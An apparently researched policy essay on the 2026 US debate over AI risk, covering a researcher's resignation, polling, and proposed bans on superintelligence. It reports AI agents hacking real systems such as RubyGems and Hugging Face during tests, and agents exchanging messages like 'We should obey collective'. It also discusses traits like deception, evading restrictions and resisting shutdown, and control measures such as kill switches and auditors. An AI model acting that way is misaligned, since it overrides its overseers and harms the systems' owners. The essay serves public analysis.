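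On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported 1,224 signatories, including Amodei, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By one estimate, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. On 29 July Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

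Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complained that the letter's phrase "emerging risks" could mean hacking to the public and the end of humanity to its signers. Mowshowitz answered that the ambiguity was deliberate and correct because it let more people sign. The ambiguity also means that readers can't assume all 1,224 signers fear extinction.

Legislators had also acted before the resignation. On 4 September the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI asked the companies to work together on pacing, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). Sanders and Casar had also proposed their ban on superintelligence before the week of the resignation. Common Dreams reported on Friday 11 September that they had done so "earlier this month", while a British MP had unveiled a similar bill "this week".

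On the evening of 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. In seven posts he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reported that he also wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Later that month The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reported that the announcement had more than 172 million views, though X counts repeat views by the same person. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, calculated that it had 28 times the audience of the announcement Jan Leike made when he left OpenAI in 2024 and warned about its safety work.

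Colleagues quickly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that in the same week Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which its models broke into real systems, during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. On 11 September the *Wall Street Journal* and Politico reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked a coding service, RubyGems, months before they reached Hugging Face.

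On 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay in which he gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI was speeding up AI research, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what swarms of agents could do. According to Alaska Native News, he proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI models, agreed with him. Sanders called the executives' statements "not enough".

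President Trump told a reporter on 11 September that "it's going to be fine" and that his main worry was falling behind China. On 14 September he called Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who put him on speakerphone at a conference. Trump told the audience that fears about AI must not interfere with the contest with China. That week he also called the warnings a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", according to The National. On 15 September the Future of Life Institute held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where Sanders shared a programme with Steve Bannon, and Casar with Chip Roy, a Texas Republican who fears that AI will cause mass unemployment.

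### The case for calling it a moral panic

To call something a moral panic is to claim that the alarm is out of proportion to the danger and that people who gain from the alarm are stoking it. Josh Hammer, a conservative columnist, makes both claims in Townhall. He calls AI the scapegoat of an election year, compares the alarm to the Salem witch trials and the COVID-19 lockdowns, and accuses AI executives of encouraging panic about their own product.

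The argument is stronger if it rests on timing. Coxon expressed a conviction but offered almost no new evidence. He said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with rivals, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed an actual loss of control, and Congress had reacted much less. A critic can say that if people were following the evidence, the loss of control should have alarmed them more than the resignation did.

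Even the breach may have been less remarkable than it looked. Matt Suiche, an engineer at a security company, said his firm had obtained similar results without using the latest models. Mark MacCarthy, a technology policy scholar at Georgetown University, told The National that careless products and testing, not the growing ability of AI, had caused the incidents, so an agreement to slow progress would not address the cause.

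These are good points, but they do not show that people had no reason for alarm. Hubinger and Williams, who know the systems from the inside, backed the warning under their own names. Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to believe he was pretending. He kept shares in OpenAI, but he had accused that company too. An insider can be sincere and still be wrong. Still, outsiders had learned that some of the people who knew most were frightened, and in the same week they learned of two further sets of break-ins.

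Suiche and MacCarthy dispute the remedy more than the danger. If agents built on older models can do what OpenAI's agents did, the danger is wider than alarmed people suppose, and a pause on frontier models would leave much of it in place. MacCarthy wants the government to require safety tests before and after release and to hold companies liable for harm.

The inference from a break-in to extinction remains the weakest part of the alarm. OpenAI took about a week to notice what its agents had done. This is good evidence that it could not reliably control them, but much weaker evidence that such agents will one day be able to kill everyone, or that they would try.

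Hammer also quotes Edmund Burke, who said that a representative "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices" his judgement "to your opinion". Burke's argument does support a politician who refuses to vote for a measure just because frightened voters want it. But his reason was that legislators hear the arguments before they decide, and in September the House of Representatives was in recess until November. House Democrats wanted to cancel the recess. Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that rushing would mean losing the race to China. Burke's argument is a better reason for holding hearings than for calling the warnings a hoax, which implies that there is nothing to debate.

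Hammer's other model is Abraham Lincoln, who rejected the idea that a local majority could vote to allow slavery. He objected that the people with most at stake had no say. Supporters of a pause make a similar complaint about companies that risk other people's lives, so the comparison does not clearly favour Hammer's side.

### Orchestration and self-interest

PJ Media, a conservative site, published the claim that campaigners staged the alarm. Its main source, the investigative writer Parker Thayer, noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post. The first three accounts to quote the post, all within 15 minutes, belonged to Daniel Kokotajlo and two other people at groups that want strict rules on AI. Thayer says the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz funds all three groups and has invested in Anthropic. A Moskovitz foundation also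 gave Coxon a scholarship of about $20,000 in 2022.

Some of this is probably right. Coxon evidently planned his announcement, as people who go public against an employer usually do. But Thayer's timeline also suggests an innocent explanation for the fast replies. Anyone who followed AI policy could have read the newspaper story and looked for the post. People paid to work on AI risk would be among the first to do so, and they would often share a donor because a few donors fund most of that field.

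Thayer also thought it suspicious that Sanders had a bill ready, and wrote that it would appear later that week. Common Dreams' dates indicate that the bill was already public. If so, the resignation did not build support for its release, though Coxon could still have timed his departure to help the bill. A larger problem for Thayer's argument is that much of the alarm came earlier or from elsewhere. Casar had called for mandatory tests in July, and more than a thousand employees had signed their letter six weeks before the resignation. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı*, the people who spread Coxon's warning included the investor Bill Ackman, the former Democratic presidential candidate Andrew Yang and Alex Berenson, a writer best known for attacking COVID-19 restrictions. It is unlikely that one donor brought them together.

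The charge of regulatory capture, that companies want rules to shut out competitors, is more serious. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, compared the AI companies to AT&T, which he said sought regulation in 1913 and got a 70-year monopoly. *National Review* suspected that Amodei and Altman would benefit if the government were "to entrench them as virtual utilities". It also said the executives might have agreed because of troubling developments they had not revealed.

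Amodei's plan gives these critics some support, because companies that agree to limit progress also agree not to overtake one another, which benefits the leaders most. Musk has a different interest, because a company that is behind gains from rules that hold back the leaders. Warnings may also work as advertising. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, pointed out that OpenAI described the July breach as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" at a time when AI companies were pushing to use their models for cybersecurity.

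Other evidence counts against the charge. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and companies rarely tell investors that their product may kill them. Juliette Kayyem, a homeland security scholar at Harvard, thought the danger was now threatening Anthropic's valuation, and said she would believe Amodei if he cancelled the share sale. Altman had said on 11 September that OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026, which partly meets Kayyem's test. The politicians who made the most use of the warnings also wanted measures the executives had not asked for. Representative Ro Khanna, for example, proposed mandatory liability, criminal penalties and a ban on AI that improves itself.

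About half of the people Politico polled thought the executives' warnings were sincere, while 26% called them marketing, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. The outside evaluators Amodei proposed could help settle which view is right by reporting whether the systems behave as the companies say.

### Fear of losing to China

People who accuse others of panic about AI often argue from fear themselves. Trump said that anger at AI could make the United States "lose a war" with China over AI. Johnson called losing the race "a threat to every single American", and *National Review* called it a risk the country "cannot afford". PJ Media, without giving evidence, named the Chinese Communist Party among the enemies who might be behind such panics.

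This fear has a reasonable basis. China's open models were closing the gap with the best American ones, and a hostile government with much stronger AI could do great harm. But the people who voice this fear rarely say how likely that harm is, or how much a particular rule would add to the chance. Sunstein finds the same fault in frightened citizens. A law requiring safety tests would delay developers far less than a halt to all training, yet Johnson's remark treats hasty regulation in general as a way to lose. Huang, who accused worried people of having a "God complex", sells the chips that the race requires, so his motives need the same scrutiny as Amodei's.

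Fear of China can also bring about the outcome people fear. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if all slowed down but whoever slows alone may lose. Each government can point to the other's speed as its reason for not stopping. Coxon, who helped train models at both companies, said the industry showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China and used it to justify pushing ahead. His remark suggests that fear already influences the companies' decisions about AI, whether or not voters are afraid.

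Americans seem to want both safe AI and a lead over other countries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll of 2,051 adults taken from 16 to 18 September, found that most wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% thought the opposite, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. These results are compatible because someone who wants to beat China can still put safety first when forced to choose.

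### What the polls asked

The most quoted figure of the month, that 63% of Americans think AI could destroy humanity, came from a Politico poll. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported this as terror, but the question was about risk, and a person can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

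A month later, ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos found that only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. That is close to Politico's result, which falls to 37% if moderate answers are left out. Wording explains most of the spread in other polls too. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) got a higher figure by asking whether people were concerned about something that could "potentially" happen. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* got a lower one by asking 3,008 registered voters whether extinction was likely. The oldest figure here comes from Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

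| Poll | View that respondents expressed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, May 2023 | AI could threaten civilisation | 61% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Politico, September 2026 | A significant risk, or almost certain | 37% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
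| ABC News, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

The wording of questions about a pause matters just as much. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have said yes to both. When Politico made people choose between pausing and continuing, 48% wanted to pause, 31% wanted to continue, and 22% did not know. Its pause option said AI was already good enough, and its other option mentioned the benefits of more advanced AI. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until companies or regulators could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down.

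Campaigners who quote the two-thirds figure and critics who quote the 30% can therefore both be accurate. When people can choose to slow AI without stopping it, that is the most common preference. CBS found that very few people wanted development stopped, compared with Quinnipiac's 30%. The difference may be because Quinnipiac's option included a condition for starting again. If so, people care about whether a decision can be revised.

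Several other results look more like discernment than panic. ABC's respondents ranked the dangers sensibly. About 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure systems, which it had just done, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, and 54% that it would increase inequality. Extinction came last. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves. Half of ABC's respondents said AI was good for them personally, although 57% thought it bad for society, a distinction that a panicking public would be unlikely to draw.

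The hacking result may partly reflect the publicity around the July breach, since Sunstein would expect people to rate a danger higher after hearing of a vivid example. The breach was also real evidence that AI can hack secure systems, so people should have raised their estimates somewhat, and we can't tell from a poll whether they raised them too far. The 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity are harder to defend, since they were far more certain than Hubinger, who gave more than a 10% chance. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* warned that majority opinion is a poor guide to reality on this question. That is true of the size of the risk, but the public's order of priorities could still be useful to legislators.

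### Whether opinion had already shifted

Hammer wrote of a "sea change" in less than a year, from a public split on AI to one that expects an apocalypse. His evidence for the earlier split is a December 2025 poll about data centres rather than AI itself. Americans had wanted caution on AI for years. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that in August 2023, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

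Public opinion had also turned against AI before September. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Gallup found that attitudes toward AI had cooled in 2026, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that by May, 40% of voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% thought it very urgent.

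The alarm hardly changed these measures. On 30 September Quinnipiac reported that 53% expected more harm than good from AI, slightly fewer than in March. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. With 1,277 respondents, the margin of error is nearly three points, so chance could explain the rise. Between 24 and 28 September, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. If anything, that was lower than the 72% of 2023, though the two questions differ.

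People may instead have started to care more about a view they already held. In Jain's poll, taken from 29 May to 3 June, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues. The rounded figures imply that about 7% of those who thought extinction likely did so (two of 27 points), compared with 5% of everyone else (four of 73). Believing that AI will probably end humanity made almost no difference to what people wanted politicians to work on, which is strange if they meant it literally. In September 69% told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news of the companies' call for a slowdown. That shows attention, but it would take a comparable question about top issues to show how much more people had come to care.

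### A cascade among elites

Some facts fit Kuran and Sunstein's theory of availability cascades well. A vivid story about one man spread much further than a technical disclosure, and most of the people who repeated Coxon's warning had no independent knowledge of the systems. If Coxon is right, insiders had also been under reputational pressure to sound reassuring. He wrote that executives and senior researchers expressed fear privately but softened their language in the press. Once he had spoken, it was easier for Hubinger and others to say publicly what they already believed.

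Other facts don't fit a cascade well. In a cascade, people take their beliefs from those around them, yet the public's beliefs barely changed. Hubinger and Williams had their own reasons for concern, as did many of the employees who had signed the July letter. Dissent was also easy. The president, the speaker of the House and the head of Nvidia all dismissed the alarm in public, whereas people who urged caution at Love Canal risked being accused of joining a cover-up. Dissent may have been riskier within particular groups, such as Democratic politicians before an election.

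The September alarm therefore looks more like a cascade among politicians, journalists and executives, who suddenly found it safe or useful to voice a worry that most of the public had been reporting to pollsters since 2023. The theory applies to reassurance too, since Trump's supporters had no more independent evidence that the warnings were a hoax than Coxon's admirers had that they were true.

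Affective intelligence theory predicts that frightened people will put aside party habits and look for information. The Pro-Human Assembly, which had both Sanders and Bannon on its programme, fits this prediction, as does Politico's finding that 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Widespread distrust of both parties seems to fit too, but the alarm probably did not cause it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 trusted neither party on AI, but ABC found that about the same share, roughly half, trusted neither party in April and in October.

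Party differences also appear to have widened after Trump took a side. In Politico's poll, 34% of Trump voters and 43% of Harris voters saw a significant risk or thought destruction almost certain, a gap of nine points. In ABC's poll a month later, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, a gap of 16 points. The questions differed, and Politico grouped people by their 2024 vote while ABC grouped them by party. If the widening is real, it fits the other half of the theory, in which anger at a familiar enemy sends people back to their party. The polls measured perceived risk and concern but did not separate fear from anger, so they cannot show which emotion was stronger.

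The polls only partly fit Albertson and Gadarian's finding that anxious people trust whoever seems able to protect them. In ABC's polls, the Democrats were level with the Republicans on handling AI in April and led 26% to 19% in October. But people did not turn to the insiders who had raised the alarm. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted the companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down.

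Some people were worried but saw nothing they could do about it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who expected self-driving trucks to take his job and compared AI to *The Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. If Aristotle was right that deliberation needs some hope, voters like Theusch may have needed a credible remedy more than another warning.

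## What legislatures and governments did with the alarm

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several laws in response to the alarm but passed none. The strictest, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. One of its two sponsors is already promoting a narrower version.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, based the case for it on the summer's break-ins, citing admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had hacked into other companies' systems. It also quoted messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another, such as "We should obey collective". These are frightening but hard to interpret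 without the rest of the exchange. It said OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, although the company had noticed suspicious activity after about a week.

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released with the announcement, defined it as AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance in a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Critics could have argued that some chatbots already met that test. The press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as AI that "exceeds" human cognitive ability in most domains, or that would be able to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The definition thus narrowed during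 the three weeks when the alarm was greatest. Townhall's hostile description of the bill in December used "matches or exceeds", which was closer to the summary than to the bill.

The bill also prohibits systems that fall short of superintelligence. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill lists six such traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.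 The announcement of 3 September also named the ability to resist shutdown commands.

The pause would cover any system whose training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already on the market. Read literally, this would also stop a company from fixing a model already in use, for example by training it to refuse requests that exploit a newly discovered weakness. After the pause, developers would have to submit their plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before releasing a system.

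People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces it to dissolve.

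### Whether the bill would ban existing AI

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies already have. Its best evidence is the sponsors' statement in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill prohibits both abilities. Reason concedes that it is debatable whether current models "greatly" accelerate research, but the bill also prohibits the ability to automate research, without that qualifier.

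The other traits have the same problem. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one, and a model that finds software flaws for programmers to fix can find the same flaws for a criminal. A ban on possession could also apply to people who have downloaded an open model. California's legislators made a similar mistake in AB 1064, the vetoed bill on children's chatbots, and later corrected it.

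The criminal penalties make vague wording more dangerous. An engineer who suspects that a model can deceive people and keeps working on it might be acting recklessly under the bill. But there is a reason to punish recklessness, because if prosecutors had to prove that someone intended a disaster, they could never convict an executive who knew about the danger and hoped for the best, which Coxon described as gambling.

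Casar partly answered Reason's criticism before it was published, telling reporters in September that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about "medical breakthroughs". That is true of the pause, which applies only above the computing threshold, but the prohibition on precursor traits is a separate provision. In the press release, however, Casar says the bill would "immediately halt" some dangerous capabilities, including AI that develops new AI in place of humans. The department would also supervise the removal of such capabilities. This suggests that the sponsors do mean to cover some current systems, and that a company could keep a model after removing the forbidden trait. But developers have no reliable way to remove a model's ability to deceive while keeping its ability to hold a conversation, so the burden would be much heavier than Casar's remark to reporters implies.

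People who share the sponsors' fears also disagree about the bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety group. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

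### Who would end the pause

Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative commentary, accepts that the dangers are serious but objects to a cabinet department that would decide which AI systems may proceed. It cites the losses of the Postal Service and Amtrak, while conceding that these do not prove an AI regulator would fail. Its better argument is the political one that the department would answer to the president.

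Supporters of the pause have as much reason to worry about this as conservatives do. Presidents nominate the secretaries of federal departments. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A president with that view could appoint a secretary who wrote weak rules and ended the pause within months. A president who wanted to stop AI altogether could prolong the pause by never fully staffing the department. In both cases the pause would last as long as the president liked, whatever researchers had learned about safety. A condition that outsiders could verify, such as a passed safety test or an expiry date that Congress could extend, would be harder to manipulate.

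The sponsors' case for acting before other countries do has a similar weakness. Casar told NPR, in WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), that American rules would show that the United States was serious about a deal with China. He added that Chinese companies train their models on American ones, so strict American rules and export controls would slow both countries. If he is right about the training, a pause would shrink the American lead less than his opponents fear. But the lead would shrink more if Chinese developers could improve their models without American ones, and his argument needs evidence that they can't.

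Sanders compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That history supports a treaty more than a pause that one country begins alone. The United States began deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983, while it was negotiating, and the two leaders signed the treaty to remove them in 1987. Inspectors could also count missiles, which are easier to find than a training run spread across data centres.

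### Narrower proposals

| Proposal | Main measure | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bans superintelligence and six precursor traits, and pauses work on the largest systems | The ban is permanent, and the pause ends when a new department is staffed and has written rules |
| Khanna's plan | Bans AI that improves itself and changes its objectives without human input | Until federal safeguards exist |
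| Casar's "skinny" bill | Bans AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI | Until people have better control |
| Senator John Kennedy's bill | Requires a "kill switch" in AI models | Not a pause |
| Amodei's outline | May require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to develop its successor | Applies again to each such model |

Khanna's plan avoids some of the drafting problems in the Sanders and Casar bill. According to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, it would place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory, reporting to a new agency. It would impose criminal penalties on people who disabled safeguards or logging, or who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. Auditors can observe these acts and prosecutors can prove them in court, whereas a dispute about a model's latent capacities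 might never be settled.

Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed a simpler remedy, a kill switch. It would help with a model that misbehaves on its developer's own computers, but only once somebody notices the misbehaviour, which took OpenAI about a week in July. It would do nothing about copies that a developer no longer controls. For this reason, California's SB 1047 limited its shutdown rule to copies still in the developer's hands.

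Amodei proposed his legislation around the beginning of December. AI safety experts warned that it would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), and Casar answered, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control."

The experts' worry can be illustrated with a hypothetical company that takes six months to develop each model and cannot start on the next until the wait is over. A wait of two to three months would lengthen each cycle to eight or nine months, slowing progress by a quarter to a third. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If the wait slowed that pace by a third, progress would still be about 1.3 times as fast as in the earlier period.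 The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models during the wait. So the wait is worth having mainly if independent testers use it to examine the new model, and only if someone has the power to extend it when they find a problem.

METR attributed most of the faster improvement to the use of AI in research. The day after it published the estimate, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. On a podcast released on 11 November, he called a "skinny bill" against RSI a priority for the next Congress and thought the bill might attract Republicans.

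The change in Casar's priorities slightly supports Madison's argument for delay. In September he sponsored a ban on six traits, and by November he was concentrating on the one that outside evaluators had just measured. A technical estimate moved him, rather than a vivid story. But Republican leaders caused the delay by refusing to act, and did not plan it as a chance to learn.

The skinny bill would still need to define "recursive self-improvement." When an interviewer asked Casar how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which uses the phrase once and never defines it. Legislators would have to decide how much of the work of building its successor an AI system may do. A rule that required people to choose the research goals and approve each training run would be easier to enforce than a ban on "accelerating" research, because a good search engine also accelerates research.

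### Why Congress did not act

Some legislators had a moderate option ready before anyone resigned. The *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, from Trahan's House office, outlines a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that would give the government's existing AI testing centre a basis in law. It defines terms such as "critical safety incident" and "independent verification organization", which belong to a scheme of disclosure and outside checks like the one California's experts recommended. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that early in September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to fast-track pending AI oversight bills. Culpepper would expect public anger to give such legislators a chance to act, but here their leaders did not allow it.

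Speaker Johnson refused to cancel the House recess, saying on CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the developers to understand the technology. That reason would apply equally when the House was in session. But legislators are no better qualified to design aircraft or medicines, so they create agencies that employ people who are. Johnson later told CNBC that he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary. Vice President JD Vance said that the companies could already prevent bad outcomes by themselves. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said in remarks that The Week reported.

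Trump argued on 29 September that the companies would be careful because "their companies are at stake", and that they would be "policing each other". That incentive is real but limited, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. A disaster that did far more damage than that to other people would therefore weigh too little in its decisions. Falling behind a rival is also a likely loss, while a catastrophe may seem remote. The argument works better for the ordinary failures that ruin a company's reputation than for the dangers that caused the alarm.

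His administration had based its policy on the same assumption. An executive order had ruled out mandatory licences for new models, and another measure in June created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. In September Trump announced an "AI Force" and an AI czar to lead federal policy. An accord signed at the White House took the same voluntary approach.

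States moved faster than Congress. Newsom signed an order in September to speed up a California law calling for independent oversight of AI companies, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. The Los Angeles Times noted that potential 2028 presidential candidates were hurrying to show they took the issue seriously, which suggests they expected voters to still care about it in two years.

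### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, ten days after Coxon's resignation, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Antitrust law protects customers' interest in having companies compete to improve the products they pay for.

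The subscribers' difficulty is that American courts require evidence of an actual agreement, and several executives who say similar things in the same week may each be speaking for themselves. If the companies did agree on limits, though, a good motive might not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

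Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to issue guidance.

A voluntary accord therefore carries the least legal risk for companies when it commits them to little. They can promise to test models and report accidents with little risk, but a promise to develop more slowly invites another lawsuit. A statute avoids this problem because companies that obey a legal limit have not agreed on it among themselves. Even an executive who dislikes regulation could accept this argument for legislation.

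### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), describes AI as a newly prominent issue. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots.

Extinction is missing from that list, although it had dominated the news in September. Politicians' choices largely matched the message test of October 2025, in which extinction ranked last. The new majority can fairly claim that voters want it to do something about AI, but not that they voted for a pause on frontier models, because few candidates asked them to. A legislator who cites the election to justify the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would be using votes the way Change.org's petition used signatures.

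Companies and campaigners both spent heavily on the midterm elections. Sanders complained in September that AI giants were putting tens of millions of dollars into them. Transformer, which covers AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring safety rules did well. It also judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

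Together, those two findings make the groups' records weak evidence of what voters think of AI. In a year of large Democratic gains, any group that had backed mostly Democrats would have done well, whatever it campaigned on. Campaign groups also like to support candidates who are going to win anyway. A better test would compare similar candidates in similar districts, some with a group's help and some without.

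The results may still influence Congress, because legislators respond to what they believe about elections. Many had reason to fear that supporting regulation would bring heavy hostile advertising, and they have now watched candidates survive it. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely. Such an effect would fit Culpepper's account of business power, even if the issue of AI changed few votes.

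Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when a new Congress meets, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of its original sponsors, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democratic agenda from the first day. Any bill will also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, so a narrow measure that some Republicans could support has better prospects. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas in any case. These would let legislators question under oath the people who build the systems, which they did not do in September before demanding or dismissing a pause.

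### Britain and the United Nations

Britain also had a bill to ban superintelligence, which Perrigo (2026) linked to the American one in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* on the day Coxon resigned. Its sponsor, Alex Sobel, is a Labour backbencher, and backbenchers' bills seldom become law unless ministers give them parliamentary time.

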